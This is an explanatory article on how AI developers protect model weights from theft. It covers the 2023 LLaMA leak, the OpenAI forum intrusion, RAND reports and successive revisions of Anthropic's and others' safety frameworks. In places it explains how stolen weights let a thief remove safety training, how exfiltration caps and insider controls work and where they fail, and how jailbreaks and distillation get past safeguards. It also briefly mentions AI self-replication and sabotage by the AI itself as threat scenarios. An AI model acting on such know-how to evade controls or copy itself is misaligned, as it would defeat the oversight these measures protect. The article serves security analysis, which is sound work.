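# Breaches, espionage cases and outside warnings that preceded stronger security for AI model weights

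## Model weights, safety frameworks, and how to tell whether an event changed a policy

Between 2023 and 2025, the companies that build the most capable AI systems published increasingly strong promises to protect their models from theft. In the same years, the weights of Meta's LLaMA language model leaked, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets. Employees, the research organisation RAND and government bodies also called for better security. There is evidence that some of these breaches and warnings led to the promises, but for others there is little evidence beyond the order of the dates.

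### Model weights

A large language model is a very long calculation. Engineers choose its structure, called the architecture, and training sets its billions of numbers, called the weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. In a report on securing weights, RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, though RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal it.

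While a developer holds the only copy of a model's weights, customers use the model through the developer's servers. The developer can monitor and block requests, close accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A single stolen copy ends this control, as Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The thief can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can remove the refusals with some further training. The developer can't undo the theft, because anyone with a copy can make more. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly.

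The harm from stealing a model depends on what the model can do. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, said that theft of its latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. Less than a year later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed one. Nevo concedes that an old model loses value in a race between countries, but a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

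### Design discussions and hardware designs

Neither the OpenAI intrusion nor the Google prosecution appears to involve the theft of weights. According to The Star, the OpenAI hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. The Google case concerns designs for AI chips and data centres. People often describe all such cases as "stolen AI secrets", which hides how much the stolen material differs.

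Design discussions contain techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls "algorithmic insights". Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to train them. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival that obtained this method before publication would have had no new model to run immediately, but would have gained an advantage in each later generation. Because an insight can improve many models, some insights may be worth more than any single model.

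Chip and data-centre designs are further removed from a working model than weights are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name computing power, data and algorithms as the three main inputs to modern AI, and hardware designs contribute to the first. Whoever steals them still has to manufacture the chips, build the data centres and train a model. The designs could therefore matter a great deal to a state or company able to do all that, but they would be of little use to anyone else.

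The defences differ too, which matters for tracing causes. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, so a company can protect them by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. At a hypothetical cap of 10 megabits a second, one terabyte would take about nine days to get out, long enough for someone to notice, while a ten-kilobyte forum post would take less than a hundredth of a second. A developer could therefore guard its weights very well and leave its messaging system as exposed as before. But protecting know-how does depend on protecting weights, because weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accordingly treat weight security as a base, to which the protection of know-how adds further measures.

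### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, that four more joined later, and that twelve had published one by December 2025.

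Most safety frameworks tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. The developer defines a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches or comes close to the threshold, the policy calls for stronger safeguards. In many of the policies, the company also says it will stop deployment or development until those safeguards are in place.

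Eleven of the twelve policies (all but that of Naver, a South Korean company) include security for model weights. The fuller commitments have three parts: the capability that triggers them, the protection the company promises, and the attackers that protection should stop. In the version of its policy that METR quotes, Anthropic promised that models above certain thresholds would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale of protection, which runs from SL1 to SL5, with each level meant to stop more capable attackers.

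Other texts commit their companies to less. Meta promised protection against hacking for its most dangerous category "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets the company judge what is practicable. Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for AI that can fully automate AI research, but added that the whole field would have to adopt it. Ticks for "weight security" beside eleven companies show that they addressed the subject, but reveal little about how hard the weights are to steal.

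Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that its design meets the baseline requirements of that law and of the European Union's code of practice. Legal duty is therefore itself a reason for the newest frameworks.

### Promises and installed controls

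Controls are the measures a company has actually put in place, such as locks, permission rules or alarms, as distinct from the framework, which is a document. Anthropic described its controls in unusually concrete terms in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protection that its policy required above certain danger thresholds. It reported more than 100 controls, including one that requires two people to authorise access to the weights and another that lets staff computers run only approved programs. It also reported the cap on outgoing data described above, which it called "preliminary".

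Nevo's arithmetic in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris shows the value of limiting access to weights. If 50 employees can each read the full weights, and the company is 98% sure that each one is honest, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, assuming their honesty is independent. The company can raise that figure by reducing the number of people who can copy the file on their own, but not merely by mentioning "insider threats" in a policy.

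Outsiders can read a company's security commitments but can seldom check whether it has met them. AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of the companies' safety practices, notes that security plans "aren't self-implementing". A company may reach its own threshold before the promised protection is ready, and the highest level would probably take a couple of years to prepare. The blog also argues that a company's actual security can shape its commitments. Shortly before Anthropic had to meet its security standard, it added an exception for some insiders, "presumably" because it could not satisfy the old wording. That explanation is inferred from timing and deserves the same suspicion as any other such inference.

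An incident might therefore change a company's security practices or its published policy without changing the other. The cases below mostly concern published policies, because anyone can compare their dated versions. An event that left no trace in a policy may still have changed the company's practices.

### Four dates, three questions

For each case the test begins with four dates:

1. when the event happened;
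2. when the company knew of it;
3. when the public knew of it;
4. when the policy changed.

Dates cannot prove that an event influenced a policy, but they can rule out some of the ways it could have. If the public learned of an event only after the policy changed, press coverage of the event and reactions from customers and legislators cannot have caused the change.

The next three questions are whether the policy or the company that wrote it mentions the event, whether people who took part say the event influenced the policy, and whether the new text addresses the specific weakness that the event exposed.

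The answers give each case one of three grades. A *documented link* means the policy or its author names the event or report as a reason or source. For example, the policy of Magic, a developer of coding models, says its security measures draw on RAND's recommendations. A *supported link* means people involved say the event or report influenced the policy, or the new text addresses the specific weakness. *Timing only* means the revision followed the event and nothing else in the record connects them. The scale is specific to this reference. Its middle grade is the loosest. Almost any competent security plan mentions insiders and access rights, so a match between the new text and the weakness has to be fairly exact to count for much.

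A policy revision soon after an incident is only weak evidence that the incident caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company revises its framework every eight months whatever happens. For an incident on a random day, the chance that a revision follows within six months is 6/8, or 75%. If the incident did force a revision, the chance is close to 100%. Seeing a revision within six months therefore multiplies the odds of a causal link by at most 1/0.75, or about 1.3. Incidents and revisions can also share a cause. As models become more capable, they become more worth stealing and more dangerous in the wrong hands, so attempted thefts can increase and policies can become stricter without either causing the other.

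The OpenAI intrusion illustrates the test. The hacker got in early in 2023, and executives told staff at a meeting that April, according to two people who spoke anonymously to the New York Times, whose account The Star carries. The public learned of it in July 2024. Fortune (2024) also gives the April date but cites the Times, so it is not independent confirmation. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023, after staff had been told but before the public knew. In it, the company promised to tailor security to its riskier models "to prevent model exfiltration", meaning unauthorised copying of the model out of the company.

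Public reaction to the intrusion could not have influenced the framework, which appeared more than six months before the intrusion became public. If the intrusion shaped the text, it did so through people inside OpenAI who already knew about it.

The framework's introduction mentions voluntary commitments that OpenAI made in July 2023 and similar policies at other organisations. It does not mention the intrusion, but this is weak evidence that the intrusion had no influence. Executives had decided to keep the incident private, so the introduction would probably have left it out either way. The promise does not closely match the breach, since the hacker read a discussion forum and the promise concerns copying the model. The promise also has other possible explanations. In October 2023 OpenAI was already asking publicly what malicious actors might do with stolen weights, in a post connected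 with the British government's AI Safety Summit, and its statement for that summit described investment in safeguards against insiders. Dawn discussed the framework alongside another event, the board's dispute with chief executive Sam Altman. The dates and text alone support only a link in timing, though testimony from inside the company could strengthen it.

Testimony and official explanations also need careful reading, because a company has an interest in which cause the public believes. Admitting a breach can alarm customers and invite regulators. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave the example of the SolarWinds hack, a spying campaign that got into more than 200 organisations through a supplier's software updates. He said it is hard to know exactly what the attackers took, partly because private companies often try to play down the effect. OpenAI's executives may have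 been sincere in their reasons for not disclosing the breach, which were that the hacker took no customer data and that they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Their silence still left a real event out of the public account for over a year, which can mislead anyone tracing causes.

Crediting foresight, on the other hand, flatters a company. When the framework came out, OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, explained it by the need for "science", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Once the intrusion was public, OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said that the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT". Both statements may well be true, but a company would also want to make them if a hacker had frightened it into action. An explanation that embarrasses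 the company giving it therefore deserves more weight than one that flatters it. Even a documented link between an event and a policy records only the reason the company gave, which may not be its actual reason.

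## What developers promised about weight security, version by version

Anthropic's promises about weight security are the easiest to follow over time, because the company dates each version of its safety framework and attaches a changelog. The promises begin with a blog post, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), and continue through nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, goes back to the first version, and no entry lists a leak, theft or breach as the reason for a change. Some revisions tightened the promises, some loosened them, and several did both.

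| Date and document | Protection promised for weights | Attackers | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023, *Frontier Model Security* | Two people to approve access to critical systems; secure software standards; neither fully in place yet | Advanced attackers and insiders | Models are becoming more capable and strategically important |
| 19 September 2023, version 1.0 | At ASL-3, non-state attackers are unlikely to succeed, and states face significant expense | Hackers, terrorists, industrial spies and, in part, states | A stolen model could enable a catastrophe |
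| 15 October 2024, version 2.0 | At ASL-3, weights are "highly protected" against most attackers | Adds employees and untargeted state campaigns; excludes states that target Anthropic | A year's experience with the first policy |
| 31 March 2025, version 2.1 | Adds protection against states for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress | States, at the new higher level | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 |
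| 14 May 2025, version 2.2 | ASL-3 standard narrowed by a footnote | Excludes staff with access to systems that process weights, and insiders compromised by a state | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks ASL-3 covers |
| 24 February 2026, version 3.0 | Keeps ASL-3 protections; recommends protection against states to the whole industry | From small teams up to leading states, depending on the model | One developer acting alone may not make the world safer |
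| 2 April to 8 July 2026, versions 3.1 to 3.4 | No change | No change | Clearer thresholds, outside review, handling of reports |

### Two-person approval, July 2023

In the July 2023 post, Anthropic recommended that nobody have standing access to the systems on which a company trains, stores and runs its most advanced models. Anyone who needed access would ask a colleague, give a business reason and get in for a limited time. Anthropic called this two-party control and compared it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. Anthropic thought even a young AI company without a large budget could manage it.

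It also recommended building models under two existing standards for secure software. These are the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts, which helps a company show where finished software came from. Together they would give every model a chain of custody back to its developer.

Anthropic wrote that it was still putting these practices in place. It set no deadline and tied no measure to a particular model, so the post was closer to advice for the industry than to a commitment. Anthropic also urged governments to make both practices a condition of public contracts and to work with AI companies as they do with banks and other critical infrastructure.

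Anthropic said future models could upend economies and national security. It did not mention the LLaMA weights, which had been circulating for four months by then. Anthropic published the post four days after it and other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, and none of the breaches was as close in time.

### Version 1.0, September 2023

Two months later, Anthropic (2023) made the advice a condition in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set up AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The models of the day were at ASL-2. For those, Anthropic promised to defend against opportunistic attackers, limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats.

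Anthropic's ASL-3 category covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security ready before it trained such a model, and to pause training if it did not. The security was meant to make hackers, terrorists and industrial spies unlikely to steal the weights, though Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. It was also meant to prevent states from stealing the weights without significant expense.

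Anthropic's reason was that a malicious actor who stole an ASL-3 model could use it as a weapon, and could almost certainly remove its safety training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model.

An appendix listed the controls. Staff would work with the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and their computers would run only approved software. More than one person would have to authorise sensitive actions. A red team, meaning staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, would test for insider threats. Anthropic credited the list to a then-unpublished RAND report on securing weights.

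Anthropic also promised to share its training techniques only with staff who needed to know them, which protects know-how as well as weights. It guessed that ASL-4 would require making theft prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from many employees and from the model itself. It expected this to take new research and several years of planning.

OpenAI's beta framework followed three months later and likewise tied the strength of security to the risk of the model.

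### Version 2.0, October 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, described its ASL-3 requirements as less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes. Measures that version 1.0 had required became measures Anthropic expected its approach to include.

As Anthropic bound itself to fewer controls, it moved the detail to a web page, which lists planned ASL-3 controls dated October 2024 and labelled non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). The list is more specific than anything in version 1.0. An employee would need a hardware security device, a justification and a colleague's approval to get temporary access to the weights. Anthropic would also plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweep its offices for hidden surveillance equipment.

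The new list of attackers changed what Anthropic had promised, although the company called it a clarification. The list named employees among the attackers the standard should stop, whereas version 1.0 had addressed them only through its controls. It also excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, whether through new methods of attack or by compromising an insider. Anthropic dropped its promise that theft would require significant expense from a state, and the only state attacks it still promised to protect against were broad, untargeted campaigns. A state that wants the weights of a leading model will presumably target one of the few companies that have them, so the exclusion removed most of the protection against states that the earlier promise had offered.

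Anthropic also dropped its ASL-2 commitment to protect against distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model very large numbers of queries and trains a copy on the answers. It reasoned that its ASL-2 models had not yet reached potentially harmful capabilities. The rule about who may know the training techniques was no longer in the ASL-3 standard, which now focused on the theft of weights, though it remained in the non-binding list. This was a step backward in protecting against the kind of theft seen in the OpenAI intrusion, in which the hacker took design discussions.

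Version 2.0 set stricter rules for checking security. Anthropic promised to plan for audits, independent validation of its assumptions about attackers, and regular tests by expert red teams. It expected that roughly 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security or closely related tasks. It also promised to rehearse for emergencies, including a security incident involving model weights. If it could not meet the ASL-3 standard in time, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, and as a last resort it would delete the weights.

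The general reason for the revision was a year of experience. On its web page, Anthropic admitted to some lapses in that year, such as finishing a round of evaluations three days late and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests. None of these concerned security. Reporting small failures makes a company slightly more believable when it reports no large ones, though it is much easier to admit to a late test than to a stolen file.

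### Version 2.1, March 2025

Version 2.0 had a single threshold for AI that does AI research. A model could cross it by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic required ASL-3 security in both cases and expected to need protection against states as well, especially in the second.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a separate threshold for each ability. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI development now required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against states. A model that could automate the work of a junior researcher required only ASL-3, and the policy dropped its earlier expectation of stronger security.

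This tightened the written policy at the upper threshold, where an expectation became a requirement. But Anthropic had yet to specify what ASL-4 would involve, and it dropped its earlier promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into such levels.

Anthropic never had to apply the new requirement. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the lower of the two research thresholds, though it was finding this increasingly hard to establish with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both thresholds.

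### The insider exclusion of May 2025

In version 2.2, Anthropic changed the footnote that set the scope of the ASL-3 standard. It had promised to reduce "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. It now promised controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded "sophisticated" insiders, along with any insider whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access and not by skill, which makes the word misleading. A sophisticated insider has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider can do neither, so even a skilled hacker in the finance department counts as basic. The two-party control that Anthropic recommended in 2023 works through such requests for temporary access, so the standard does not cover the people whose jobs involve the weights.

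Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its page of updates. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers that the standard covers, so a reader who skips the footnote will think Anthropic promised more than it did. The promise would not cover any of the 50 employees in Nevo's example.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons danger behind ASL-3 arises when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was less likely to happen through theft than through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. In its view, employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk because there were relatively few of them. For AI that automates junior research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft.

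The weapons argument is incomplete because a single thief can give large numbers of people an unguarded model by posting the weights online. A developer can patch a jailbreak but cannot recall a leaked file, so theft could account for much of the expected harm even if it is the less likely route. Anthropic itself had warned in version 1.0 that a stolen ASL-3 model carried a significant risk of catastrophe.

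AI Lab Watch's suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old wording fits the timing, since Anthropic activated the standard later the same month. It also fits one aspect of Anthropic's stated reasons. The weapons threshold had the same wording in versions 2.0 and 2.1, so Anthropic could have made its argument about jailbreaks seven months earlier. By May, however, the company would soon have to show that it complied.

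A more innocent explanation is that someone noticed the problem while drafting the report Anthropic had to write before activating the standard. That report had to argue that Anthropic met the requirements, and its drafter could have noticed that the wording on insiders was stricter than the danger justified. In both explanations the approaching deadline prompted the revision, and neither requires an outside incident.

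Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company met the standard. Anthropic had promised a third-party review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the weights were secure.

The exclusion left all of Anthropic's controls in place. In the same month, Anthropic reported a two-person rule for access to the weights, and such a rule works mainly against the people the footnote excludes. Anthropic no longer had to show that the rule would stop them.

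The wording also leaves unclear whether the standard covers a rival company paying an employee with access to steal the weights. Corporate espionage teams stayed on the list of attackers that the standard should stop, but the standard excludes sophisticated insider risk, and Anthropic did not explain which category such a theft would fall under.

### From requirement to recommendation, 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It put protection against states in the industry recommendations.

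For AI that could dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic recommended security roughly at SL4, the second-highest step on RAND's scale. Its own plans were more modest. It would run research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers, keep full logs of its AI development, and use AI to search those logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Version 2.1 had required state-level protection, but Anthropic would now work towards it and recommend it to others, which is the clearest loosening in the series.

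Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In a post published with the new version, Anthropic (2026) also cited what it had learned over more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

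Applied to weight security, the argument holds only while another equally capable model is easier to steal, because a thief would then take that one and Anthropic's extra effort would achieve little. If Anthropic has the most capable model, its weights are the ones worth stealing, and a competitor's poor security doesn't justify weaker security at Anthropic. Anthropic allowed for this in an appendix. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and the commitment lapses once it no longer believes it does.

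Anthropic had already written in a footnote to version 2.0 of its policy that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind and Meta had also attached conditions to their promises, so by early 2026 all three companies had made their strictest security provisions depend on competitors or cost.

For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so on paper existing security did not get weaker. But it removed the list of attackers in and out of scope, along with the insider footnote. In the matching recommendation to the industry, Anthropic called for precautions against "opportunistic" theft, a word it had earlier used for the attackers ASL-2 should stop. Its strictest industry recommendation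 did address insiders, proposing controls that would hold even against staff with the highest level of access, including a company's chief executive.

Version 3.0 was stricter about disclosure. Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months describing the security measures it has in place, and an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it grades in public but does not treat as hard commitments. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Some goals do not concern theft, such as a method for finding jailbreaks, which the company completed in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

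Versions 3.1 to 3.4 of Anthropic's policy did not change the promises about weights, but some of them changed the thresholds that trigger those promises. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the research threshold if overall AI progress was constant or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Such a change can delay a security recommendation without altering the security passages, so comparing only those passages would miss it.

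The July version also added one small restriction, on information rather than weights. Anthropic had been sharing its complete Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now promised only that at least 200 employees would receive them, because some contents were highly sensitive and the company was growing.

In late November 2026 Anthropic raised the security it required of itself before training its next generation of models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had delayed the first stage of training from November to January, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest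 frontier model to address security* that chief executive Dario Amodei was prepared to wait longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

Amodei also said that no safety or security incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. That explanation is flattering to the company because it implies foresight, but an explicit denial still deserves somewhat more weight than a changelog with no mention of incidents, because a later disclosure could prove the denial false.

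## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, March 2023

Unlike the OpenAI intrusion and the Google case, the LLaMA leak gave strangers actual model weights. The leak was public and happened six months before the first safety framework, so everyone who later wrote one could have known about it.

### From application form to torrent

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), presented the models as a way for researchers without large computing budgets to study the technology. Meta offered the weights under a noncommercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and decided case by case on applications from academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Approved applicants received a download link.

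About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, while Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* dates it to the evening of 2 March.

Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They did so in a pull request, a proposed change that any visitor can read while the project's owner decides whether to accept it. In the title, according to Tech Newsday, they suggested that Meta "save bandwidth by using a torrent". The proposed change put the link beside Meta's application form.

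For a short time, the leaked model could also be downloaded from Meta's own servers. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, told The Verge that he had started downloading the torrent, grown impatient and looked through the files he already had. One contained a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser published the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Ninety minutes after that, he had copied all the weights to a commercial hosting service and pointed his download script there.

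Meta also sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted one that called a user's copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's script, and GitHub applied it to 403 repositories containing the script or copies of it. This removed directions to the weights from a popular site but did not affect the torrent or the files people had already downloaded.

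Meta publicly defended how it had released the model. A spokesperson told Vice that the company had shared LLaMA for research, as it had with earlier models, and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The company still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness. According to Fortune (2023), it said it would not end its open research practices.

### Running the models

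*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, gives their sizes as 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion weights. Presser measured the whole download at 235 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight.

Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. Presser put the price of renting an A100 at $2 an hour. At that rate, the training would have cost about $2 million, excluding staff, experiments and the three smaller models. Presser quoted one user who was running the same model on a single rented A100 for $1.50 an hour.

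That user had made the model fit through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The largest model needs about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than the chip's 80, but about 65 at one byte.

Stella Biderman, who directed the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA, because most people could not run the largest version. The smaller versions became easier to run within days. On 10 March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released software that stored each weight in half a byte, which cut the second-smallest model to just under eight gigabytes. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the software developer Willison (2023) described running this model on his laptop the next morning. Touvron and colleagues had reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more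 than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. By 13 March other people had the smallest model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and on a phone, but both took ten seconds or more per token, too slow to be of much practical use.

Meta had trained LLaMA to continue a text but had not tuned it to hold a conversation as ChatGPT does, and many early users thought it was poor. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code for choosing each next word, which did nothing to discourage repetition. After changing them, he judged the model close to GPT-3. Know-how can therefore matter even to someone who has the weights, but in this case one experienced hobbyist found better settings within days and published them.

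### Why better locks would not have helped

All the evidence suggests that one of the approved applicants leaked the weights. Presser inferred this from the download link in the torrent, since Meta sent such links to people it had vetted. He did not think a Meta employee was responsible. Presser was not neutral, because he had helped spread the model, and Meta refused to tell The Verge where the leak had come from. But Meta's complaint that people had circumvented the approval process fits his account, and nobody reported a break-in.

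Meta had sent the files out on purpose, and the breach occurred when a recipient passed them on. The leaker was therefore neither an intruder nor an insider in the usual sense of an employee or contractor. The controls that AI companies later promised, such as two-person approval and a cap on outgoing data, would not have prevented the leak, because Meta was letting outsiders download the model at 220 megabytes a second.

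Meta's screening of applicants could not have prevented a leak for long either. Nevo's arithmetic about 50 employees applies even more strongly to outside researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta approved 500 people and could be 99% sure of each. The chance that none of them would leak the model is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Meta also has less control over outside researchers than over employees, who work on company machines and can lose their jobs. The researchers have the files on computers that Meta can't inspect.

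Tracing leaked copies might deter some recipients, but it identifies a leaker only after the weights are out. Presser expected Meta to find the leaker by checking its list of links, which was possible only because the leaker had carelessly left the link in the torrent. The files themselves seem to have carried no identifying mark, since Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who compared the leaked version with the official one for The Verge, found that they matched.

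A developer can prevent such a leak by running the model on its own servers and letting researchers use it there, without giving them a copy. But outsiders can then study only what the developer lets them see, and Meta had released LLaMA because it thought restricted access was holding back research into bias and misinformation.

### Warnings and defences

The Verge reported that Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, called the release "a terrible idea" and told people to expect large amounts of personalised spam and phishing. Willison, who was delighted to have the model on his laptop, listed romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalisation among the likely harms.

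The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but that there were no documented cases. They did not count students cheating or websites publishing AI-written filler as malicious use. They were writing within days of the leak, so their observation is better evidence about earlier models than about LLaMA.

In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with the model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article that favoured open release, made a similar complaint that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence. It gave the example of a Stanford group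 that had tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, named the result Alpaca, and was withholding Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta.

This argument counts against access restrictions that fail to prevent leaks, but it can support opposite policies. A company can keep the weights to itself or release them to everyone. Di Ferrante preferred openness because it would stop OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only suppliers of advanced models. Biderman worried that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make companies more reluctant to share.

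Meta's access restrictions also had not prevented misuse by people who obtained the model legitimately. Software engineer Alfredo Ortega turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that he said he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking him to account for it. They were the senior Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The subcommittee had heard testimony on AI the month before from witnesses including OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Hawley's office, 2023).

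The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks, called the spread of the model predictable, and wrote that Meta "should have known" it would happen. They complained that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk and had done little to stop the model from helping with crimes. They wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, whereas LLaMA produced one.

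They also conceded that open models help researchers find and fix flaws, and that keeping AI expertise inside a few companies could stifle competition. The letter's frauds and cyberattacks were predictions, and its examples of what people had already done with LLaMA were mild. People had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder and to build Stanford's Alpaca, which its makers took offline partly because it gave false information.

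Several of the senators' questions addressed the weakness that led to the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving them access through its own servers. They also asked whether Meta had changed its policy on sharing models because of the leak, and whether it had rules for withholding a model that was highly capable at particular tasks. Such rules are the central idea of a safety framework. The first framework appeared three months later, but Meta did not publish its own until 2025.

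Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the letter "politics of intimidation" aimed at open-source developers. He read it as pressure on Meta to reconsider its whole position on openness. If that was the aim, the letter failed, since Meta went further towards openness six weeks later.

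### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, and largely dropped the access restrictions that had proved weak with LLaMA. Companies as well as researchers could download the weights for free and use them commercially. Users had to accept an acceptable-use policy, but Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) observed that it would be hard to enforce once the model was out.

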